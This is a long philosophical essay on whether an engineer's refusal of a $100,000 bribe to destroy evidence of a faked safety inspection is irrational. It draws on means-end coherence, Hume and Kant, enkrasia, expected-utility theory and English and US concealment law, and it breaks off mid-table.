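# Is it irrational to refuse a bribe to conceal a crime? What "rational" means when no goal is given

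## The offer, the refusal and the charge of irrationality

In his encyclopedia article *Rationality*, the philosopher Paul Weirich says that rationality in its ordinary sense is reasonableness. A rational person, in this sense, has justified beliefs and sensible goals, and chooses well in light of them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have sharpened that idea in different ways, and their versions can lead to different judgments of the same act. Suppose someone is offered money to do wrong, knows they would gain by taking it, and refuses. Some theorists, for simplicity, equate rationality with self-interest, so the refusal looks to them like a mistake. Followers of Immanuel Kant, who hold that a rational person acts in accord with moral principles, would say the mistake is taking the money. A bribe to conceal a crime is a good test of these views because the gain is money and the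 objection to taking it is mostly moral.

### The case and its figures

An engineer has a record showing that her manager faked a safety inspection before a fatal accident. Someone offers her $100,000 to destroy it. If she does, there is a 10% chance that the concealment will be discovered, in which case she will lose the bribe and a further $400,000 in penalties and lost earnings. She believes that concealing the crime would be wrong, and she refuses.

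| What she does | What follows | Probability | Change in her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Nobody finds out | 90% | +$100,000 |
| Accepts | Exposure | 10% | −$400,000 |
| Refuses | Nothing changes | 100% | $0 |

Accepting would leave her $50,000 better off on average, so anyone who counts only money can object to her refusing. Three assumptions keep other issues out of this objection. Her evidence supports the 10% estimate, so the problem doesn't come from a bad guess. If she refuses, she loses only the bribe. She has only two options, although a real engineer might also take the money and keep a copy, or refuse and go to the police.

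Ordinary speech often blurs material payoff, self-interest and ends, which differ in this case. The *material payoff* of an option is the money and other worldly advantage it brings the chooser, minus any penalties. *Self-interest* is how well the chooser's life goes as a whole, which may include more than material payoff. Ten years of dreading discovery would count against accepting the bribe even if the crime were never discovered. An *end*, or goal, is what a person is trying to bring about for its own sake. The $100,000 is probably not an end for anybody, but a comfortable old age might be, and so might the families of the dead learning the truth.

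A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, whatever the motive. The engineer prefers refusing the bribe to accepting it, whether she acts from duty, fear or dislike of her manager. Weirich points out that some theorists, for technical reasons, define preference so that people always act on their preferences. On that definition, advising people to choose what they most prefer has no force because they already do. Nor can anyone accuse the engineer of choosing against her own ranking, since by definition she ranked refusing first. The ordinary sense, in which a person can prefer one thing but do another out of weakness, is the useful one here.

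Lastly, a *reason for action* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. This definition is deliberately thin. The moral philosopher Bernard Gert proposed a richer one, on which reasons are conscious rational beliefs that can make some otherwise irrational actions rational. In *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action*, Ruth Chang objects that Gert's definition cannot identify what the dispute is about. Many people think that desires can be reasons, and his definition would treat their disagreement with him as a misunderstanding of the concept.

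### What the law makes of the bargain

In England and Wales the engineer would commit an offence as soon as she agreed to take the bribe, before she touched the record. Section 5 of the *Criminal Law Act 1967* applies to a person who knows or believes that someone has committed a sufficiently serious offence, has information that might materially help to convict the offender, and "accepts or agrees to accept" something of value for not disclosing it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. An exception for making good the loss that the offence caused, or for reasonable compensation, lets an injured party settle for repayment, but it does not cover the engineer, who has lost nothing.

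Whether the manager's offence is serious enough depends on the charge. Under section 4 of the *Criminal Law Act 1967*, the offence must either have a sentence fixed by law or be one for which an adult with no previous convictions could receive five years. Section 4 also creates a separate offence that fits the destruction of the record better than section 5 does. It covers any act done without lawful authority or reasonable excuse and with intent to impede an offender's arrest or prosecution. The maximum sentence ranges from three to ten years, depending on how serious the offender's crime was.

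Under American federal law, a person who knows of a federal felony and "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known the same" to the authorities commits misprision of felony (18 U.S.C. 4, in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of the federal criminal code). The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. The offense requires concealment but not payment, so an engineer who turned down the money, left the record in its file and told nobody would seem to fall outside it. It also covers only federal felonies, and a faked inspection might break only state law. 18 U.S.C. 873, which govinfo prints under the heading "Blackmail", addresses paid silence more directly. It applies to anyone who receives money "as a consideration for not informing" against a violation of federal law, and the maximum prison term is one year.

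So the bargain is a crime on both sides of the Atlantic, at least where the manager's own offence qualifies. That does not make it irrational to accept. If only gain matters, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty is an expected loss, and the $400,000 already includes it. People who agree about every figure in the table can still disagree about whether the illegality of an act is a further reason against it, apart from any expected loss.

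### What the charge leaves out

Suppose a colleague hears the story and calls the engineer irrational. The colleague hasn't specified what standard the engineer fails or whose ends that standard takes into account. It is also unclear whether the colleague means that refusing was a mistake or only that accepting would have been fine.

*Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of what people usually mean by "rational". Participants described a rational person as logical, analytical and unemotional, and a reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. They were also asked about the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to share with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the split. They expected a reasonable person to share between 7 and 20% more than a rational one, and on average they said they would share more themselves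 than they expected a rational person to. If the colleague uses the word as these participants did, "irrational" means something close to "passed up money", and the colleague could say it while thinking that the engineer had judged well. These findings concern only how people use the word, and a common usage can still be confused.

In *Is it ever rational to be immoral?*, a short answer to a reader's question on a philosophy website, Thomas Pogge (2009) finds two ambiguities in the question. "Rational" may mean only choosing the means that are foreseeably most effective for given ends, or it may also allow criticism of the ends themselves. On either reading, it may mean "rationally permitted" or "rationally required".

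Pogge's example is a person whose overriding end in life is to make a sister happy. The sister's greatest wish is a golden necklace, which the person cannot afford but could steal. On the thin notion, which takes ends as given, the theft is permitted and even required, because it is the most effective means to the end. Adding that some combinations of ends are irrational because they conflict does not change this, since the thief may have no other ends. Pogge argues that the single end could itself be irrational only if it were irrational to lack the overriding end of complying with morality, and he thinks that this would stretch the ordinary sense of "rational" beyond recognition. His answer to the reader is therefore yes, and he concludes that it can also be irrational to be moral, because the thief would be irrational to hold back.

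The engineer, unlike the thief, believes that concealment is wrong, so the corollary can't be applied to her directly. Pogge closes with two unanswered questions about a person's own moral *beliefs*: whether acting against them could ever be rational, and whether doing what they require could ever be irrational. The engineer's refusal falls under the second question. Nor can we call her irrational under the thin notion without first specifying her ends. Refusing defeats her purpose if she wants nothing in life except money, but it is the only suitable means available if she wants no part in hiding how people died.

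The necklace also shows that the thin notion is no doctrine of selfishness. The thief takes a risk for somebody else's happiness. Self-interest is a separate standard, and so the standards that a critic might have in mind include at least these:

- coherence, the fit of a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences with one another, which some philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), take to be the whole of rationality;
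- self-interest, by which the refusal fails if it makes her life go worse;
- reasons, by which it fails if the considerations against refusing defeat those in favour.

The question of whose ends count applies across this list. The colleague may be attributing their own end to the engineer. Most people would like an extra $100,000, and it is easy to infer that she must want it more than anything else at stake. Even if only her ends count, there is also the question of when she has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes a theory on which a person has most reason to satisfy her present desires, and contrasts it with rational egoism, the view that an act is rational if and only if it best serves the agent's own interest. Rational egoism counts the whole of a person's life, so she ought to pay into a pension that she will want later even if she does not care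 about it now. If an engineer scorns the money at forty but wishes at seventy that she had taken it, her refusal might be rational on the present-desire theory and irrational on rational egoism.

### Required, permitted, forbidden

A theory of rationality can require an act, permit it along with some alternative, or forbid it. "Irrational" means forbidden, but "rational" can mean either required or merely not forbidden. Common usage favours the stronger reading, since people tend to speak of *the* rational thing to do, as if there were only one, but of *a* reasonable thing to do. In more than five billion words of online news, Grossmann and colleagues found that "the" appeared before rational actions and decisions 1.41 times as often as before reasonable ones, while "a" appeared before reasonable ones 3.84 times as often as before rational ones.

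Gert built his account on the weaker reading. In his view "irrational" is the basic concept, and a rational action is one that is not irrational. *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of lecture notes from McMaster University, gives his definition of an irrational action as one that harms the agent, or makes harm to the agent more likely, without an adequate reason. A reason may concern harm or benefit to anybody, and it is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people think it is. By this definition, the charge against the engineer is unlikely to hold. Passing up a windfall is hardly a harm, and many otherwise rational people would consider the deaths an adequate reason for a much larger sacrifice.

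Kurt Baier's review *Justified Morality* summarises Gert's general conclusion as the claim that rationality always allows acting morally and sometimes requires it. Gert did not think that anyone could prove more. If rationality ever prohibited acting morally, a person would have to recommend either irrational or immoral behaviour. If it always required acting morally, every immoral act would be irrational, including those plainly in the agent's interest. These arguments persuade only people who find the consequences unwelcome. A thoroughgoing egoist will readily accept the first consequence, and a Kantian will accept the second.

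Joshua Gert, his son, gives a different explanation of why permission is so common. According to Christian Miller's review of *Brute Rationality*, Joshua Gert's 2004 book, a reason can make an otherwise irrational act permissible or make an act required, and a reason that is very strong in the first role may be weak in the second. His examples are altruistic acts that would bring about a greater good at some personal sacrifice or risk of injury. The good is a strong enough reason to make the sacrifice rational, but a person who declines to make it is not irrational. Similarly, what the engineer owes to the dead could fully justify giving up $100,000, yet it could still be rational for her to take the money. Many philosophers hold instead that rationality always requires acting on the stronger reason, so an act is permitted but not required only when the reasons are evenly matched or cannot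 be compared.

Given these verdicts, we can separate three claims that people often treat as one: that refusing is irrational, that accepting is rational, and that accepting is right. Weirich cites a general principle that rationality is attainable, so a theory should not forbid both of the engineer's options. That leaves three possibilities: only refusing is rational, only accepting is rational, or both are.

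| Verdict on refusing | Verdict on accepting | Is refusing irrational? | Is accepting rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Forbidden | No | No |
| Permitted | Permitted | No | Yes |
| Forbidden | Required | Yes | Yes |

If refusing is irrational, then accepting is rational, but accepting can be rational without refusing being irrational. In the middle row, both are rational. A critic who has shown that the bribe is a good deal has therefore shown, at most, that one of the two lower rows is correct, and needs a further argument to establish the last. The table does not cover whether accepting is *right*, which is a moral question. Pogge's thief is rationally permitted to steal but still does wrong by stealing, so a person could grant that accepting the bribe is rational and deny that it is right without contradiction.

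### The candidate meanings

In the thinnest sense of "rational", a person is rational if she takes suitable means to her ends, whatever they are. Economists and decision theorists tighten this into a requirement to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that represents a person's preferences and need not measure money or pleasure. Rational egoism judges acts by the person's interest instead of her ends, so whether the engineer's refusal is rational depends partly on whether keeping such a secret would be good for her. The economist Amartya Sen uses "commitment" for choosing an act out of duty or principle even though it does not serve one's own welfare. If commitment can be rational, a harder question is whether it can be rational to refuse no matter how much money is offered. In the most demanding sense, being rational means responding to reasons that hold whatever one wants.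 On this view, the engineer would have a reason to keep the record intact even if she cared only about the $100,000.

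## Rationality as fitting means to ends

A critic who calls the engineer irrational in the thinnest sense has to name an end she intends and show that refusing the bribe fits badly with it. The conditions for a bad fit are strict, and passing up a useful opportunity does not meet them.

### Means-end coherence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally incoherent if, at the same time, she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

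Every part of this definition rules something out. Someone who intends to go to Alaska may refuse to fly there, because she can go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows it will hurt does not have to intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork if she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. And because wanting is not the same as intending, a person can go on wanting a BMW without intending to do the kind of job that would pay for one. The philosopher Joseph Raz observes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

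The philosopher John Broome states a slightly broader requirement in his handbook chapter *Rationality*, where he points out that people seldom believe a means is strictly necessary. His requirement is that a person who intends an end must also intend the means if she believes that she would not achieve the end without it and that the means will not come about unless she intends it. Someone who intends to visit Venice, believes she won't get there without buying a ticket, and does not intend to buy one violates this requirement, even if she admits that she could in principle walk.

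Suppose the engineer intends to get rich and believes that she never will unless she takes this money. If she does not intend to take it, she is incoherent. Suppose instead that she intends to have no part in hiding how people died. Destroying the record would be taking part, so she can achieve this end only by refusing, and she would be incoherent if she kept the end but did not intend to refuse. The figures are the same in both cases, but the verdict reverses because her end is different.

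Showing that refusing is irrational is also harder than it looks. An engineer who thinks she could get rich by starting a firm is not incoherent if she turns the bribe down, and neither is one who would merely like to be rich. The average gain of $50,000 shows at most that the bribe is a good means, whereas the definition concerns means she believes are necessary. Even a small chance of getting rich another way may be enough to make her refusal coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry discusses a person who believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she is unwilling to do, but who sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think she can rationally go on intending to arrive on time, while others would say she can only have it as a goal, a weaker attitude than intention. An engineer who refuses the bribe and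 buys a lottery ticket is in much the same position.

Many people would have both ends. If she intends to get rich and also to avoid helping to conceal the crime, and believes that the bribe is her only way to get rich, then she cannot intend the means to both. She has to give up one of them, and means-end coherence does not determine which.

### Three ways to restore coherence

Suppose she intends to get rich, believes that only the bribe will make her rich, and does not intend to take it. She is then incoherent, as her critic hopes, and there are two ways to state what rationality requires of her.

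- **Narrow scope:** if she intends the end and believes that the means is necessary, then rationality requires her to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if she intends the end and believes that the means is necessary, she intends the means.

The narrow and wide versions sound alike, but only the narrow one lets us conclude from her end and her belief that rationality requires her to take the bribe. To comply with the wide one, she can stop intending to get rich, stop believing that the bribe is the only way to do it, or intend to take the bribe.

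The usual argument for the wide reading concerns a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If we also think that people ought to do what rationality requires, it follows that he ought to intend it, merely because he has adopted a bad end. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most find it unacceptable. The wide reading avoids it, since the ruler can give up his intention to stay in power instead.

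On the wide reading, even if the engineer intends to get rich, the irrationality lies in refusing the bribe while she keeps that intention and believes there is no other way to fulfill it, not in the refusal itself. To show that she must take the money, a critic would need the narrow reading and would have to accept what it implies about the ruler.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out difficulties with the wide reading. This reading treats the three escapes as equals, but they don't seem equal. If the engineer convinced herself that she would get rich some other way, only because she disliked the idea of the bribe, she would have become coherent by wishful thinking. Defenders answer that a separate rule against basing a belief on a mere wish covers this fault. It also seems odd to say that dropping the end *complies* with the requirement, when it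 looks more like making the requirement no longer apply.

A more serious problem arises if she can't stop intending to get rich and can't give up the belief either. She can then be coherent only by intending to take the bribe. If she ought to be coherent, and people ought to take whatever means are necessary to what they ought to do, then she ought to intend to take it, and the wide reading allows bootstrapping after all. Michael Bratman answers that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. A person who cannot revise an end is not governing herself in that part of her life, so she has no such reason there. John Brunero replies that she may not know that she is stuck. She could think the matter over carefully and decide in favour of the means, which looks a lot like self-government. It may be better to doubt that people always ought to take the necessary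 means to what they ought to do, a principle some philosophers reject on other grounds.

### What fits and what there is reason to do

The trouble in these cases comes from treating two questions as one. Someone who asks what it would be rational for the engineer to do may be asking which choice would fit the rest of her attitudes, or what she has *reason* to do. The second is what she would ask herself while deciding, or ask a friend whose advice she wanted.

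A person can act coherently without having a reason to act that way. This can happen because of a mistake about the facts. A man who intends to drink a gin and tonic, and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, acts coherently when he pours it into his glass, but the facts give him no reason to drink it. It may also happen because of the person's ends. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a button will do it, acts coherently if he presses it. Whether he has any reason to press it depends on one's theory of reasons. On a desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken as a whole, for things they want for their own sake, so he does have a reason. On a value-based theory, reasons depend on what is worth achieving, so presumably he does not.

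Broome argues in *Practical reason* that whether someone is rational is a separate question from what she ought to do. Rationality is a property of a person's mind, so two people whose minds are otherwise alike are equally rational, even if one has gin in her glass and the other has petrol. But what they ought to do often depends on the world outside their minds, so it can differ even when they are equally rational. Those who think rationality consists in responding to reasons reply that only the reasons available to a person through her evidence count.

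If investigators already had a copy of the record without the engineer knowing, destroying the original would hide nothing, and one of her reasons for refusing would be weaker than she thinks. Her refusal would still fit her beliefs and intentions just as well. Similarly, an engineer who cares only about money and takes the bribe may be fully coherent and still have had a reason to refuse.

### Hume and Kant

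The classic statement that reason cannot criticise ends is by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that nothing can conflict with truth or reason unless it represents things as being a certain way. A passion, his word for desires and emotions, doesn't do that. Anger, he says, has no more reference to anything else than thirst has, or being more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore be unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgment, either that something exists when it does not, or about causes and effects, so that the person chooses means that will not work. If a passion involves neither mistake, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it".

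Hume chooses deliberately extreme examples. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer one's "own acknowledg'd lesser good" to the greater. The last example applies to the engineer. Even if she agrees that she would be better off with the money, her refusal is not contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief. If she refused only because she wrongly thought that exposure was certain, Hume would say that her judgment was unreasonable and that her aversion would go once she saw the error. His view does not favour refusing, however. By the same standard, an engineer who wants the money more than she minds the concealment does not act contrary to reason if she accepts it.

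Many philosophers use the label "Humean" for the view that instrumental rationality is the only practical kind. Philosophers disagree about whether Hume himself accepted even that kind. Hume says that, strictly speaking, only judgments can be unreasonable, not passions. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard conclude that he was a sceptic about practical reason as a whole, since on this account failing to take the means to one's ends could not itself be contrary to reason. Kieran Setiya has argued against that reading. Broome's handbook chapter takes Hume's remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger more narrowly, to mean that the preference breaks no requirement of rationality. Broome assumes that Hume recognised strong reasons against the preference, since it is contrary to both morality and prudence.

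A case of Broome's poses a problem for Hume's view as an account of instrumental rationality. A man intends to live, and he knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He is plainly irrational, though none of his beliefs is false. Korsgaard points out that rage, depression or grief can also keep people from taking the means to their ends without any mistake of fact. Nor does a false belief always make someone irrational, as when a driver bound for Memphis stays on the wrong road because he believes that it goes there. Because Hume's test depends on false belief, it wrongly counts the singer as rational and the driver as irrational. An engineer who was determined to have no part in the concealment, but who in a daze signed for the money while knowing what it was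 for, would be irrational in the same way as the singer.

Korsgaard, quoted in Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, also objects that Hume seems to identify a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with what he actually does. If we identify people's ends by what they do, nobody can ever fail to pursue their ends. The definition of preference that Weirich mentions, on which people always act on their preferences, has the same effect.

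In 1785, Immanuel Kant expressed the relation between means and ends as a command. A *hypothetical imperative* tells someone to do something as a means to an end she has, such as taking the law school entrance test if she intends to go to law school. If she drops the end, the command no longer applies to her. Kant contrasted this with a categorical imperative, which applies whatever a person's ends are. He thought hypothetical imperatives needed "no special discussion", since anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means within her power, so far as reason decisively influences her.

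Kant thought of imperatives as addressed to beings who can disobey them. Without the qualification about reason's influence, a person who did not will the means would not count as willing the end, and nobody could break a hypothetical imperative. The more usual reading, then, is that rationality *requires* a person who wills the end to will the means. Kant also saw that this requirement applies whether or not the end is good. A poisoner who neglects the steps needed to kill his victim fails in the same way as a doctor who neglects the steps needed to cure a patient. For the engineer, "take the bribe" could only be a hypothetical imperative, and she can escape it by not having the end it serves.

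### When nobody has named an end

The question of whether it is irrational to refuse a bribe to conceal a crime does not include a goal, so we cannot judge the refusal by means-end coherence. If we have not been told what the engineer is trying to achieve, there may be an answer that we cannot give. If she has no goal that either choice would serve or frustrate, neither choice violates the means-end requirement, and if that requirement were the whole of practical rationality, both refusing and accepting would be permitted.

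Money is useful for nearly all ends, which explains why turning down $100,000 looks strange. But money may not be necessary for any end that a given person intends, and it is no use for the end that taking the bribe would defeat.

The engineer's attitudes can still clash in other ways. She would be incoherent if she believed contradictory things, intended both to refuse and to accept, or had preferences that ran in a circle. Rationality also requires, roughly, that you intend to do what you believe you ought to do. In *Enkrasia*, Broome (2013) calls this requirement "enkrasia"; failing to meet it is *akrasia*, or weakness of will. His fuller version adds that you must believe the act is up to you. If the engineer believes that she ought to refuse and that refusing is up to her, but intends to accept, she violates enkrasia.

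In the case as described, she believes that concealing the crime would be wrong. That is a moral belief, whereas Broome's "ought" means what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone could think the concealment wrong and still believe that, on balance, she ought to take the money, and enkrasia would then count against refusing. But if she believes that she ought, all things considered, to refuse, then refusing satisfies enkrasia and accepting would violate it. This at least partly answers Pogge's question of whether a person could be irrational in doing what her moral beliefs require.

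Enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do, is only part of an answer, because it too is a test of fit. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, describe an environmental activist, Ava, who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the wide reading of enkrasia, she can become coherent by dropping that belief. An engineer tempted by the bribe could likewise become coherent by ceasing to believe that she ought to refuse it, whether or not she has good grounds to change her mind. Enkrasia also applies to what people intend, not to whether they succeed. *The Enkratic Requirement* gives the example of somebody who fails through clumsiness, so an engineer who means to keep the record safe but shreds it by accident has not been irrational.

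Violating enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do, does not always make someone irrational overall. Broome's example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave. Huck violates enkrasia if he does not intend to do so, but the intention might conflict with so many of his deeply held moral beliefs that he would be more rational overall without it. Similarly, an engineer who had persuaded herself that loyalty obliged her to destroy the record, but could not bring herself to do it, might be less incoherent than she seemed. Broome admits that it is controversial whether enkrasia is a requirement of rationality at all, perhaps because complying with it can take a difficult effort of will.

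### Whether this could be all of practical rationality

Some philosophers hold that instrumental rationality is the only kind that applies to action. If the claim is about coherence, enkrasia (intending to do what you believe you ought to do) and the ban on conflicting intentions seem to be counterexamples, although a defender could try to reduce them to means and ends. More often the claim is about reasons, and Korsgaard, Hampton and Robert Nozick have each raised a version of the same objection to it.

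Philosophers say that a reason for an end "transmits" to the means. If there is reason for the engineer to help the families learn the truth, there is reason for her to keep the record. But transmission requires a reason that already exists. If principles of transmission were the only truths about reasons, there would be no reasons for any end, and so none for any means. Korsgaard likewise argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. Unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to them. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, ask how the fact that a means is necessary can give someone a reason to choose it if the end isn't worth achieving.

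Hampton directs her version at people who accept the instrumental principle because they distrust objective norms. She argues that the principle is itself an objective norm, since it applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. So a critic who tells the engineer that she must take the means to her ends, but that morality does not really constrain her, has to explain why the first norm is more respectable than the second. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay replies that there may be no instrumental norm. He argues that such a norm would have to be one that people could violate but could also reasonably be expected to satisfy, and that no interpretation meets both conditions. If he is right, Hampton loses her example of an objective norm, but the critic also loses the norm that the engineer's refusal was supposed to violate.

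Defenders of the instrumental view can avoid the objection about transmission by adopting the desire-based theory, on which a person has reason to pursue whatever ends her strongest desires favour. James Dreier uses a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 to try to show that reasons of this sort have a special status.

In Carroll's story, a Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without persuading him, because the Tortoise already has enough premises but refuses to draw the inference.

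Someone might have an end and know the necessary means, yet refuse to take them. Persuading her to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier infers that nobody can give such a person a reason to do anything. On his view, a person must accept instrumental rationality to be open to reasons at all, and he concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

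The conclusion seems to go further than the argument supports. A person may need a certain capacity to respond to reasons even if that capacity does not determine what the reasons are. The engineer must be able to see that refusing is the way to stay out of the concealment, or no consideration against concealment could guide what she does. It does not follow that her reason for staying out is that she wants to. The parallel with belief also counts against Dreier's view. Troy Jollimore suggests that the available evidence may give a person reason to believe a conclusion even if she is not disposed to draw it. If the Tortoise has a reason to accept that the sides are equal, even though he refuses to infer it, then someone who does not respond to a reason for action might still have that reason.

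### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and doubt that we have reason to be coherent for its own sake. An incoherent person has usually made some other mistake, such as pursuing an end she ought to drop, and correcting that mistake would also restore coherence. Raz regards instrumental incoherence as a sign that someone's rational capacities are not working well. Having working capacities may be valuable in general, but that does not give a person a reason to exercise them on every occasion. For example, if someone cannot shake off the intention to kill his boss, there is nothing good about his carrying it out efficiently.

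Kolodny asks what reason there could be to be coherent. Even if coherent people do better in the long run, that is a reason to have a disposition, not a reason to act on it every time. He also doubts that they do better, because people can become coherent by revising the wrong attitude. He thinks the requirement to be coherent seems to have force because, when we tell someone that rationality requires her to change her mind, we are drawing her attention to what she already thinks she has reason to do. This explanation fits enkrasia well, but it has trouble with a person who knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss and instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary to carry out the plan. She is acting against her own judgment about her reasons, but she seems to have become more coherent in one respect.

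In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a comment on Raz, Broome called the title's question open. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he reported that he could find no satisfactory argument that we do have such reasons. If we have none, a colleague could show that the engineer intends to be rich while refusing the only means, without giving her any reason to take the bribe. Similarly, the fact that accepting would conflict with her belief that she ought to refuse would add nothing to her reasons for refusing.

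Some philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason. Jonathan Way points to the attention and effort that people waste on an end when they do not intend the means to it. Bratman appeals to the value of governing oneself. Alex Worsnip argues that people have reason to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate. On each of these accounts, the engineer who intends to be rich could comply with the reason by giving up that goal.

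## Maximising utility, and what utility may contain

An engineer who wants both the $100,000 and no part in the concealment has to weigh one against the other and allow for the risk of exposure. Decision theorists say she should maximise expected utility. Utility is only a number that represents her preferences, whatever they are, so maximising it does not necessarily mean taking the bribe.

### Four conditions on preferences

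In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences among lotteries such numbers can represent. A lottery here is an option that leads to one or more outcomes with known probabilities. Accepting the bribe is a lottery with a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another, and refusing is a lottery with a single outcome.

Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains in detail, rests on four conditions, or axioms. In the formulas, A ≽ B means a person ranks A at least as high as B, A ~ B means she ranks them equally, and pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that gives her A with probability p and B otherwise.

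| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her rankings do not run in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both options leaves her ranking unchanged | For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

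Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, u, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂, … are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. We can choose the zero and unit of the utility scale freely, as with temperature, but her preferences determine everything else about the numbers.

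The continuity axiom lets us put numbers on the engineer's preferences. We can assign a utility of 0 to taking the bribe and being exposed, and 1 to taking it without anyone finding out. The utility of refusing is then her break-even chance, meaning the chance of getting away with it that would make the bribe exactly as attractive to her as refusing. Her actual chance is 90%, so the bribe has an expected utility of 0.9. If her break-even chance is 80%, refusing has a utility of 0.8 and she prefers to accept. If it is 95%, refusing has a utility of 0.95 and she prefers to refuse.

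She does not have to calculate any of this. The theorem shows only that someone with orderly preferences chooses *as if* she were maximising something. The axioms rule out only certain combinations of preferences. An engineer who would rather be ruined than help to conceal a crime can satisfy all four, and so can one who would conceal it for $10.

People disagree about whether rationality rules out those combinations. Some economists treat a preference as simply a disposition to choose, which makes completeness automatic, since a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment, and a person may have no judgment about some pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. An engineer who could not say how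 $100,000 compares with the families' learning the truth would violate completeness, but it would be harsh to call her irrational for that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested the milder requirement that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without violating the other axioms.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose someone ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to swap C for A. She then has A again but less money, although she agreed to every trade.

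Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A refusal that no sum of money would change is harder to reconcile with continuity.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People make two choices about a draw from 100 tickets. The first is between $2,400 for certain and an option in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between an option in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option a person takes. By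 the independence axiom, that difference should not affect which option a person prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed known probabilities, whereas the engineer's 10% is her own estimate. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for people who rely on their own beliefs about what is likely. His axioms are stronger, but they also leave open what a person wants.

### The bribe in numbers

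Suppose that the engineer cares only about money, and that her utility is linear in money, so that every dollar counts equally however many she has. Using dollars as the unit of utility, we get:

EU(accept) = 0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 400,000 = +50,000

EU(refuse) = 0

She maximises expected utility by accepting. If the chance of exposure is q, accepting has an expected utility of 100,000 − 500,000q, which falls to zero when q is 20%. For this engineer, refusing at a 10% risk would go against her own preferences, and a critic could reasonably call it irrational.

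Now suppose that she also minds taking part in the concealment, and that she minds it as much as she would mind losing m dollars. She bears this cost whether or not anyone finds out:

EU(accept) = 0.9 × (100,000 − m) + 0.1 × (−400,000 − m) = 50,000 − m

Refusing maximises her expected utility whenever m is more than 50,000. A larger m also lowers the risk of exposure that she would tolerate:

| m | Expected utility of accepting | Chance of exposure at which the options are equal |
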